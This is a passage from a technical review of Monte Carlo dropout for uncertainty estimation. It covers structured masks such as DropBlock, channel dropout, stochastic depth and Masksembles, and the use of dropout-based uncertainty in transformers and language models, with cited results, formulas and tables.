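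They scored each combination by the average width of its intervals plus a penalty for observations that fall outside them, and compared the score with that of a Bayesian regression. The algorithm treats the three settings as the axes of a box, which it cuts into smaller boxes. It rates each box by the share of its combinations that beat the regression and by their average score. It keeps splitting a box while the smaller ones improve on it, and stops when several successive splits bring little gain.

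Amouzou and Lee ran the search on 100 simulated maps with 20,000 training points each, in 12 scenarios that differed in the smoothness of the map and the number of input variables. They tried three versions of the variance: the spread over masks alone, the spread plus a fixed noise variance, and the spread plus a noise variance that the network predicts for each location. The last version did best and beat the regression in 10 of the 12 scenarios, partly because its mean predictions were more accurate. The multipliers that worked well for it lay between 1.56 and 2.12, close to the 1.96 of a normal distribution. With the spread alone, the search needed much larger multipliers to make up for the missing noise variance.

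The good drop rates lay between 0.10 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 scenarios, but 0.10 was the lowest rate in the search, so the best rate may be lower. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.05 or 0.005 in their regression benchmark. Scoring the whole predictive distribution instead of one interval shifted the region of good settings towards higher drop rates and lower weight decay.

The settings from the simulations also worked on one real problem, when Amouzou and Lee applied them without a new search to satellite measurements of land temperature. With 135 spatial input variables and a predicted noise variance, the intervals were about a quarter as wide as those of the regression. They covered 98.6 percent of the held-out values, closer to the 95 percent target than the regression's 99.8 percent. Intervals based only on the spread over masks were less reliable, because they became three times as wide when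 the number of spatial variables rose from 135 to 250.

A drop rate chosen in this way is compatible with the variational reading, since each network still trains with one fixed rate and so fits one q. The network is then chosen by how well its intervals score instead of by the ELBO. Weight decay is harder to reconcile with this reading. In one scenario, the good region ran from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻³. For a fixed noise level, the formula that links weight decay to the prior gives prior standard deviations for the weights that differ by a factor of about 650 between those two ends. With plenty of data, a posterior may be that insensitive to its prior, but the score doesn't show whether this explains the wide range. The multiplier k is not part of the posterior and only stretches the intervals until they fit the validation data.

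## Masks that remove whole blocks, channels or layers

A structured mask gives a whole group of units one shared random entry, so the group survives or drops out together. For a linear output unit to which unit j contributes c_j, the variance over masks becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{j\in g} c_j\Big)^2$$

where g runs over the groups. If every unit is its own group, this is the formula for independent masks. In larger groups the contributions add up before squaring, which can correct both faults of independent masks in feature maps. Where nine neighbouring positions carry one signal, grouping them raises the variance ninefold, because a pass can now lose the signal altogether. An edge filter on a uniform patch has contributions that cancel, so grouping the patch lowers the variance to zero and the false edge disappears.

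### Channels and image regions

Channel dropout draws one mask entry for each channel (a complete feature map). The next layer's filters have a separate slice of weights for each channel, so setting channel k to zero is the same as setting slice k to zero at every position. This is the column removal from the variational derivation, with channels in place of units, and the rest of the derivation carries over. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, accordingly treat the change of mask as only a change of q. Masking each element of a feature map independently fits the derivation less well, because it removes different weights at different positions, while a convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere.

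*DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) proposed removing square regions instead, because neighbouring positions carry nearly the same information. For example, a dog's ear might produce a patch seven positions wide and seven high in which every value is 1. If a mask removes only the middle position, a three-by-three averaging filter centred on it still reads eight ones out of nine and outputs 0.89, so a single layer nearly restores the missing value. If the mask removes all 49 positions, the same filter outputs 0. Each layer of such filters narrows the hole by one position on every side, from seven positions across to five, three and one, so the centre stays at 0 for three layers. The network has to rely on evidence elsewhere in the image.

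The program draws block centres independently with probability γ and sets a square of side b to zero around each. To remove a share p of a map of side s, Ghiasi and colleagues use

$$\gamma = \frac{p}{b^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{(s-b+1)^2}$$

The second factor corrects for excluding centres near the border, where a block would not fit inside the map. The formula is approximate because blocks can overlap. On a map 14 positions wide, with blocks of side 7 and a drop rate of 0.1, γ is 0.00625 and there are 64 possible centres. About 67 percent of maps stay whole, and the others lose at least a quarter of their positions. Ordinary dropout at the same rate would remove about 20 scattered positions from each map. The method becomes ordinary dropout when the block side is 1 and channel dropout when the block is as large as the map.

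Ghiasi and colleagues used the method in training but not for prediction. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network rose from 76.5 percent to 76.8 with ordinary dropout, 77.4 with channel dropout and 78.1 with block dropout. They also tested each trained network under masks not used in its training. A network trained by dropping blocks tolerated the loss of single positions, but one trained by dropping single positions lost accuracy quickly when blocks were dropped.

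Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection*, kept the blocks on at prediction time. They derive a variational distribution for the case in which the block, the filter and the step between filter positions all have the same size. Every application of the filter then reads exactly one block, and losing block i is the same as setting the i-th copy of the filter to zero:

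$$W_i = z_i\,W, \qquad z_i = 0 \text{ with probability } \gamma, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

They write that the argument extends to other sizes, but their experiments used blocks of side 7 in networks whose filters are mostly smaller and overlap. The distribution also treats the copies of the filter as separate weights, whereas a posterior over the network's actual weights would change the filter at all positions together.

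Their main tests used YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. They masked blocks only in the late layers, because doing so in the early layers reduced performance sharply. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the mean average precision (mAP, the usual accuracy measure) of YOLOv5 was 0.690 without masks, 0.669 with MC dropout and 0.702 with MC-DropBlock. To test on unfamiliar data, they trained on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, and measured the entropy of the predictions on COCO, which was 0.315 without masks, 0.350 with MC dropout and 0.390 with MC-DropBlock.

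The higher entropy is weak evidence. COCO contains all 20 classes of Pascal VOC, so many of its objects were familiar. The comparison also doesn't include entropy for familiar data, so a method that raised entropy everywhere would score just as well. The paper also shows a photograph in which MC dropout, but not MC-DropBlock, mistook a loaf of bread for a sheep. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, also saw fewer such mistakes with blocks, but attribute the reduction to fewer detections overall. In one of their street scenes, MC-DropBlock missed some of the cars.

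Zhang and colleagues compared the masks within one design, using residual networks with masks before every convolution, a block side of 3 and 30 passes. They explain the benefit of structure with an identity from ensemble learning. For a two-class problem with true label y (0 or 1), let h_t be the probability from pass t and H the average over the passes. Then

$$(y-H)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y-h_t)^2 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (h_t-H)^2$$

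If y is 1 and two passes predict 0.9 and 0.5, the average squared error of the passes is 0.13, their disagreement (variance) is 0.04, and the squared error of their mean is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Disagreement therefore helps as long as it does not make the individual passes worse.

The table gives their results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the correct class. Lower is better. Agreement is 1 if five passes are right and wrong on exactly the same images. The agreement figures use a drop rate of 0.1 for every mask, while the other rows use the best rate for each mask.

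| Measure | No masks | Single units | Blocks | Channels | Deep ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Agreement between passes | – | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Channel dropout cut the calibration error of ordinary MC dropout by more than half, to slightly below that of the deep ensemble, although the ensemble was more accurate. Raising the drop rate for single units did not match this result, since it improved calibration on the CIFAR images but lowered accuracy and likelihood.

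In an active learning test, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,000 labelled images and in each round added the 1,000 images with the most uncertain predictions, until they had 10,000. Accuracy rose by 25.7 percentage points with channel dropout and by 21.1 with ordinary dropout, averaged over five runs. Channel dropout may have gained more because it chose better images or because it made better use of the added images, and comparing kinds of dropout cannot separate the two.

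### Whole layers

In a residual network, the layers that a residual connection bypasses form a branch. Stochastic depth, a training method from 2016, skips whole branches at random. In Monte Carlo stochastic depth the skipping continues at prediction time. If x_l is the signal that reaches branch l and F_l the function the branch computes, the next branch receives

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{1-p_l}\,F_l(x_l)$$

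where b_l is 0 with probability p_l, the branch's drop rate, and 1 otherwise. When b_l is 0, x_l passes on unchanged. The network loses what the branch would have added and nothing else, so each pass runs a shallower network with a complete main signal.

The protection fails at branches that change the resolution of the feature maps. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping these branches at prediction time harmed the uncertainty estimates, so they skipped them only in training. Layer dropout then gave the highest accuracy of any mask on CIFAR-100 (76.2 percent) and the lowest calibration error (0.031). It was also the least sensitive to the drop rate.

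Müller and colleagues set out a variational argument for the method. A pass is a draw of all the b_l together, with probability

$$q(b) = \prod_{l=1}^{L}(1-p_l)^{b_l}\,p_l^{\,1-b_l}$$

and each b stands for a copy of the network in which the weights of the skipped branches are zero. With L branches, q consists of 2^L points. Training with one draw per example estimates the first part of the ELBO, exactly as in ordinary dropout. For the second part, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence between isolated points and a normal prior is ill-posed, and they use weight decay as a stand-in. The quasi-KL divergence fills this gap for ordinary dropout, and because q is again a finite set of points, the same limit should work here.

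Seo, Seo and Han (2018) note in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences* that the Bayesian interpretation of dropout extends to stochastic depth with a simple modification. When they sorted CIFAR-100 images by predictive variance across stochastic forward passes, accuracy fell steadily as variance rose. The Bayesian argument applies to any random removal of weights, so it supports stochastic depth as much as ordinary dropout but gives no reason to expect a better posterior from it.

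The 2026 benchmark compared three kinds of mask in three object detectors, all trained on COCO. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with the masks on, because networks with little fine-tuning tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01. Besides mAP and calibration error, the table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the average accuracy of the remaining detections as the most uncertain ones are progressively discarded. A high AUARC means that the uncertainty ranks errors well. Each row shows the setting with the best balance of mAP and AUARC, and the threshold is the confidence below which the detector discards an object.

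| Detector | Mask | Threshold | mAP | Calibration error | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Units | 0.40 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| | Blocks | 0.40 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| | Layers | 0.50 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Units | 0.15 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| | Blocks | 0.15 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| | Layers | 0.20 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Units | 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
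| | Blocks | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| | Layers | 0.50 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Ordinary dropout detected objects most accurately in all three networks. Stochastic depth ranked errors better than ordinary dropout in all three, but its advantage in Faster R-CNN is doubtful. It had a higher threshold there, and Müller and colleagues found that the threshold affects the balance between mAP and AUARC more than any other setting. When they averaged over all workable settings, ordinary dropout ranked errors slightly better in Faster R-CNN at every mask placement, for example scoring 0.683 against 0.666 in the earlier half of the layers. Stochastic depth kept its lead at every placement in the other two detectors.

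The best setting for Faster R-CNN also gave few distinct predictions to average. It could skip only the three branches in the last stage of a 50-layer residual network, each with probability 0.1. This allows eight possible networks, but the complete one comes up in 73 percent of passes, so about 15 of the 20 passes are identical.

Neither ordinary dropout nor stochastic depth responded much to unfamiliar images. On pictures of tattoos, the mAP of Faster R-CNN with ordinary dropout fell from 0.270 to 0.064 while its entropy about doubled. The entropy of the two other detectors hardly rose, though their accuracy also fell sharply. Stochastic depth gave almost the same figures as ordinary dropout.

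### Frequency components

A feature map is also a sum of waves that run across the whole image, from slow changes in brightness to fine texture. Monte Carlo frequency dropout removes some of these waves. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* gives the rule for a convolution of input X with filter W as

$$\text{output} = \sigma\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}[X * W]\odot D\big) + b\big)$$

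where 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, which splits the map into its waves, D is a random mask over the waves, b is a bias and σ is the nonlinear function.

Ordinary dropout, which the study likens to impulse noise, disturbs a map most where the values are large. Frequency dropout removes a wave, which changes every position a little and keeps neighbours consistent. In the study's examples, its changes followed existing edges instead of appearing at scattered positions. A uniform map is the clearest case, because it consists of a single constant wave. Frequency dropout either leaves that map intact or deletes it, as channel dropout would, and neither creates an edge inside it.

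The study gives no variational distribution, and it used pretrained networks, so the weights had not been trained with this kind of noise. The table shows how much averaging 30 passes changed the Dice score relative to the network without dropout.

| Structure | Dice score without dropout | Change, ordinary dropout | Change, frequency dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.915 | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| Liver tumours | 0.606 | −11.7% | +3.5% |
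| Lungs | 0.831 | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| Prostate, transitional zone | 0.781 | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Prostate, peripheral zone | 0.627 | −0.1% | −1.0% |

The large difference is in the tumours, the smallest and hardest structures. In the peripheral zone, frequency dropout did slightly worse, but the change was not statistically significant. With each method at its best setting, frequency dropout's uncertainty also matched the network's errors more closely than ordinary dropout's, except in the tumours, where the two were similar. Each method's best setting was chosen from 18 combinations of drop rate and placement, with only 36 to 40 scans per task, so the size of this advantage at a setting chosen in advance is uncertain. In the liver and most prostate tasks, ordinary dropout did better when placed in the encoder or throughout the network, while frequency dropout did better in the decoder.

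### Designed sets of masks

The masks so far are random draws from an unlimited supply. Masksembles, the method of Durasov and colleagues, fixes a small set before training. The user chooses the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask keeps, and a scale S. The program then works as follows:

1. Create N rows of M × S zeros.
2. In each row, change M randomly chosen zeros to ones.
3. Delete the positions that are zero in every row.

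During training, every example uses one of the N masks at random, and prediction takes one pass per mask. Two masks share M/S of their kept units on average, so their overlap, the number of shared units divided by the number that either mask keeps, is

$$\frac{M/S}{2M - M/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

The more kept units two passes share, the more similar their outputs are. Suppose the units' contributions vary independently of one another across training runs, with mean zero and equal variances, and let V be the variance of a single pass's output across those runs. Two passes that share a fraction ρ = 1/S of their kept units then have a correlation of ρ, and the expected variance among the passes of one network is only (1 − ρ)V.

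| Masks | Shared fraction ρ | Overlap | Variance among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout at p = 0.1 (S = 1.11) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 V |
| S = 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 V |
| S = 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.80 V |
| No shared units | 0 | 0 | V |

These figures are only illustrative, because the units in a trained network all learn from the same data and so their contributions are not independent. But they show why passes that share nine tenths of their units can give the same answer even when another training run would lead to a different one.

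Ordinary dropout and a deep ensemble are the two limits of the scheme. With very many masks, each one appears about once in training, which is MC dropout at a rate of 1 − 1/S. With very large S, the masks do not overlap, and the network splits into N separate networks. Durasov and colleagues propose the scheme as a way to build ensembles and do not derive a distribution over the weights.

Reducing the overlap between masks requires a larger network or lowers accuracy. Keeping M fixed while S grows requires wider layers. On CIFAR-10, a Masksembles network 2.3 times the normal size matched the 92 percent accuracy of an ensemble of four networks, while MC dropout reached 90 percent. All three had a calibration error of 0.01. Masksembles took 16 minutes to train, compared with 12 for MC dropout and 40 for the ensemble.

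On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues kept the network at its normal size, so masks with less overlap left fewer units for each pass. Accuracy fell from 72 percent at an overlap of 0.7 to 70 percent at 0.2, while the calibration error improved from 0.03 to 0.02. The ensemble reached 74 percent accuracy and MC dropout 69 percent. Every method in these comparisons used four passes, which suits a set of four masks but is few for MC dropout, since it can keep drawing new masks.

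Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020), in *Dropout Strikes Back*, leave training alone and choose the masks afterwards. They measure the correlations between the units of a layer on a sample of data and collect them in a matrix C. A determinantal point process, a distribution that favours dissimilar items, then keeps the set of units A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{\det C_A}{\det(C+I)}$$

where C_A contains only the rows and columns of the kept units and I is the identity matrix. The determinant is small when kept units correlate strongly. For a layer of two units with a correlation of 0.9, the probability of keeping both is 6 percent, compared with 25 percent under ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5. A variant fixes the number of kept units. Dividing each unit by its own probability of being kept preserves the mean of the next layer's input.

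DropBlock removes correlated units together, so that the information they share is lost. Tsymbalov and colleagues instead try to keep one unit from each correlated cluster, so that every pass retains some of each cluster's information. Suppose two duplicate units each contribute c. If every mask keeps exactly one of them and doubles it, the total is always 2c, while ordinary dropout gives 0, 2c or 4c. The method thus removes the variance that comes from dropping both duplicates or neither by chance.

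On each of six regression datasets, one of the two variants had the best log-likelihood, and the first already did well with 10 passes. To test the methods on unfamiliar inputs, Tsymbalov and colleagues split the data at the median of one input variable, trained on one half, and counted the points in the other half that were more uncertain than 80 percent of the training points. An uninformative score would flag 20 percent. On a concrete strength dataset, MC dropout flagged 55 percent and the two variants 70 and 72 percent, but the standard deviations were between 26 and 28 percentage points, so this comparison is largely inconclusive.

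A simpler version drew units independently, choosing those in large correlated clusters less often, and did worse than ordinary dropout on familiar data. Because the masks at prediction time differ from those in training, none of these passes is a draw from the fitted q.

### When the groups do not fit the network

Every structured mask depends on an assumption about what the network can do without. Dropping blocks is reasonable when several locations contain evidence of the same object, and skipping branches is reasonable when each branch makes a small correction to the main signal. If the assumption is wrong, a structured mask does more damage than scattered zeros at the same rate, because it removes all the copies of a feature at once.

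Structured masks can be too destructive in early layers, whose features all later layers depend on. Ghiasi and colleagues found channel dropout too harsh on high-resolution feature maps. In RT-DETRx, block masks in the first adapted layer gave an average calibration error of 0.454 and an AUARC of 0.197, compared with 0.037 and 0.897 in the last. Block size also matters. A block with a fixed side length that covers little of a large early map can cover most of a small late one, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the likelihood of their block-masked networks deteriorated sharply at higher drop rates.

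Dropping larger groups also leaves fewer masks to draw from. Zhang and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on photographs of house numbers, and layer dropout did worse than dropping single units. It had a higher negative log-likelihood (0.147 against 0.131) and, at a drop rate of 0.1, higher agreement between passes (0.746 against 0.723). Such a network has eight residual branches, three of which change the resolution and always stay on at prediction time. The other five allow 32 different networks, and at a drop rate of 0.1, 59 percent of passes skip none of them.

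## MC dropout in pretrained transformers and language models

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists of parts with different roles, so the effect of a mask depends on which part it hits. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe how the network updates this vector, known as the residual stream. Each block makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention heads, which copy information from other tokens, and the second from a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. If h is the vector at one position, the two steps are

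$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{H} O_i V_i a_i, \qquad h'' = h' + W_2\,s(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

where H is the number of heads. V_i has one column for each token that head i can read, and a_i holds the attention weights, which are positive, sum to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each token. O_i, W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, b_1 and b_2 are biases, and s is the nonlinear function. The formulas omit normalisation.

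### Where dropout can sit

| Placement | What one zero removes | Equivalent change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights a_i | One token from what a head reads at one position | None |
| Head outputs | Everything that one head adds | O_i = 0 |
| Feed-forward activations | One hidden unit | One column of W_2 = 0 |
| Residual stream | One entry of everything added so far | One column = 0 in each matrix that reads the stream |

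Transformers often apply dropout to a component's output just before adding it to the residual stream. BERT does this, and also applies dropout to its attention weights and to the embeddings that begin the stream. As in the earlier chain of residual layers, the residual connection protects the signal from masks on a component's output but not from masks on the stream itself.

Masks on attention weights do the most damage to heads that concentrate on few tokens. Many useful heads attend to one particular word and lose their whole output when the mask removes it, so they are as vulnerable to dropout as the single critical unit in the earlier examples.

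The variational derivation fits some of these placements better than others. The network computes attention weights from each text, so they are not parameters, and dropping one does not correspond to a draw of the parameters. Dropout also usually draws a separate mask at each token position, although all positions share the same weight matrices. One pass therefore uses different weights for different tokens, as with single-element masks on feature maps. Removing an attention head at all positions avoids this problem.

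### Pretraining without dropout

The derivation also requires the training loss to average over masks. Language models learn mostly in pretraining, by predicting missing or following words in a very large collection of text. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a drop rate of 0.1, while reports on later open models such as LLaMA mention no dropout. Pretraining without dropout fits one set of weights and never evaluates a masked copy, so the masked copies do not form a distribution fitted to the posterior. Switching dropout on at prediction time is then post hoc dropout, as in the vision networks discussed earlier.

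Leaving out dropout can still be better, because a model that sees each text only once has little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT on about ten billion tokens of web text. They also pretrained two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a mixed collection of text. Some runs had no dropout, some had it throughout, and some had it only for the first 35 percent of training.

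The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage, but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. These results are consistent with Gal's analysis of linear regression, in which the best drop rate falls to zero as the number of examples grows.

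Pretraining without dropout may also make a model less tolerant of masks. Liu and colleagues found that a technique for editing individual facts in a trained network succeeded more often in BERT models pretrained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a mask is more likely to remove the only copy of a fact in a model pretrained without dropout.

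Models pretrained without dropout are often fine-tuned with it, meaning that dropout is used when they are trained further on a specific task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with rates of 0.1 and 0.15 because fine-tuning goes through its data several times. The masks then affect only the last and shortest part of training. Models of BERT's generation used dropout in both stages, so they come closer to meeting the conditions of the MC dropout derivation, and most tests of MC dropout in transformers use them.

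### Accuracy by component in 19 models

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, compared masks on the attention and feed-forward parts of 19 models with 4 to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 800 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 200 others with 100 passes. Half of the questions, which they call memory items, asked whether an answer to a question about a passage was correct. The other half, the reasoning items, asked whether a sentence was a plausible continuation of a scene. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on both.

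| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

With a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, accuracy on memory items fell by about one percentage point on average. Raising the attention rate to 0.6 lowered it by a further 20 points, and raising the feed-forward rate to 0.6 lowered it by a further 25. Raising both reduced accuracy barely more than raising the feed-forward rate alone, because accuracy was already close to chance. Feed-forward layers thus seem somewhat more sensitive to dropout than attention, but the comparison may not be clean, because BERT's standard configuration has no separate feed-forward rate, and the setting that covers those layers also masks the embeddings and the outputs of the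 attention heads.

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that reasoning withstands dropout far better than memory. The table does not support this, because average reasoning accuracy was already at the level of guessing without dropout, which left no room for dropout to reduce it.

They also report that 10 of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off than with a rate of 0.1, and advise against MC dropout for specialised models. The three largest losses were 24, 15 and 10 points, and the fifth largest was 4. These are losses in the average accuracy of single passes, though. MC dropout averages the predictions over the passes before choosing an answer, which is usually more accurate than a typical single pass, so the study overstates the loss from using MC dropout.

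The spread in this study is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 100 passes. It would be 0.035 if every answer were an independent coin toss. The RoBERTa model that lost 24 points had an accuracy of 0.497 and a standard deviation of 0.031, so its passes were hardly distinguishable from guessing. The most accurate model, a small DeBERTa, had an accuracy of 0.796 and a standard deviation of 0.016. GPT-Neo had a standard deviation of zero, which could mean that the masks never changed its answers or that dropout was never active. The standard deviation of accuracy also doesn't show which questions a model is unsure of, because two passes can be equally accurate but miss different questions.

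### Calibration compared with temperature scaling

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, tested whether MC dropout improves the calibration of a fine-tuned BERT. They compared it mainly with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on held-out examples. With two classes, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.81. Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class and adds negligible computation.

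The three tasks were deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives expected calibration errors (lower is better).

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| MC dropout in the whole network, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
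| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |

MC dropout reduced the average error by 17 percent, as much as a deep ensemble, and temperature scaling reduced it by 66 percent. MC dropout and temperature scaling both soften overconfident probabilities, but the drop rate determines how much MC dropout softens them, while temperature scaling fits the amount to observed errors. With drop rates of 0.1 for the embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers, the average error was 0.116, worse than with dropout off.

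Hossain and colleagues tested four datasets that differ from the training data. Temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than MC dropout on all four, even though the temperature had not been fitted to them. For example, the errors were 0.018 against 0.033 on image captions and 0.228 against 0.251 on a set of trick questions about sentence structure. MC dropout did not rank errors consistently better than the ordinary network, doing slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 and slightly worse on MNLI. That comparison ranks predictions by their averaged probability, so it does not test how well disagreement between passes ranks errors.

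UAT-LITE measures how much each token's embedding varies across dropout passes and reduces the attention scores of tokens that vary a lot. But at a drop rate of 0.1, with enough passes, this uncertainty measure is a third of the average magnitude of the token's embedding entries, regardless of how much the model has learned about the word. On MNLI the measure had a rank correlation of about 0.41 with the mutual information of the output, but the method was worse calibrated than plain MC dropout on all three tasks. Its ten passes also took 22.7 times as long as one ordinary run.

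### Dropout as a way to create uncertainty

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used dropout to make a model produce errors, not to measure variance over repeated passes. A common way to estimate a language model's confidence is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vector and predicts whether its answer is right. The probe needs examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a capable model answers nearly all the available questions correctly. Hager and colleagues therefore trained the probe on easy science and common-sense questions while dropout impaired the model, then applied it to the model without dropout on hard questions.

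One study compared dropout in the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table gives Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). The hard questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

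| Test and moment of reading | No dropout | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, before the answer | 0.719 | 0.267 | 0.550 |
| GPQA, after the answer | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.242 |
| MMLU-Pro, before the answer | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.397 |
| MMLU-Pro, after the answer | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.233 |

Attention dropout was better in every row, and the margin was wide when the probe read the vector before the model had answered. Hager and colleagues explain that noise added early passes through the rest of the network normally, so the result looks more like real uncertainty. As the drop rate rose, the probe first improved and then got worse. The model's internal vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the originals at a rate of 0.04, but only 0.49 at 0.24.

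Most of the gain is in the overall level of confidence. Llama answered 24.7 percent of the GPQA questions correctly, so predicting that probability for every question would score 0.186, better than any of the probes. Attention dropout also made the probe applied after the answer slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The experiment shows that masks can push a model into states that partly resemble those in which it fails, but not that the spread over masks measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

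### Attention-subnetwork mutual information

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, mask whole attention heads in a single layer of a model that has had no special training for it. Earlier research had found that many heads are redundant, so a well-supported answer should survive the loss of a few. They call the method attention-subnetwork mutual information (ASMI). It works as follows:

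1. Let the model write its answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, and keep this answer fixed.
2. Choose one layer about 60 percent of the way up the network. Run the layers below it once and store the result.
3. Drop each head of that layer independently with probability 0.15, without rescaling the others. Run the remaining layers and record the probabilities they give at each position of the answer.
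4. Repeat step 3 until there are 40 sets of probabilities.
5. At each position, calculate the mutual information across the 40 sets by the formula used earlier for classifiers, with tokens in place of classes.
6. Reduce it where the passes disagree only in wording, and average the result over the answer.

The models tested have 32 heads per layer, and each head is dropped with probability 0.15, so a pass drops about five per layer. The probability that a particular head is never dropped in 40 passes is 0.85⁴⁰, or 0.15 percent, and the probability that this happens to at least one of the 32 is below 5 percent. Kim and colleagues chose 40 passes to stay under that 5 percent limit. Storing the output of the lower layers saves more than half of the computation, so in a 36-layer model the 40 passes take about 16 times as much computation as one.

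Step 6 addresses a problem specific to language. If half of the passes predict "sleep" and the other half "sleeping", mutual information is high although the passes agree in substance. Kim and colleagues compare every pair of passes and calculate an agreement A between 0 and 1, which counts similar tokens as partly equal. Similarity comes from the vectors that the model itself uses to score tokens for output. The score for a position is then

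$$u = \mathrm{MI}\times(1-A)$$

If one group of 20 passes assigns probability 1 to one word and another group of 20 assigns probability 1 to a different word, the mutual information is 0.69. When the similarity between the words is 0.8, A is about 0.90 and the score is about 0.07. When the similarity is 0.1, A is about 0.54 and the score is about 0.32.

To judge the scores, Kim and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio. They discard answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve then gives

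$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

where "random" discards answers in random order and "perfect" discards the worst answers first. A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The quality of each answer comes from an automatic comparison with the reference.

The table gives the ratios for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. In the first three tasks, the model answers from a supplied text. TriviaQA is closed-book, so the model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining. Semantic entropy, a strong competing method, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups.

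| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| ASMI without step 6's weighting | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
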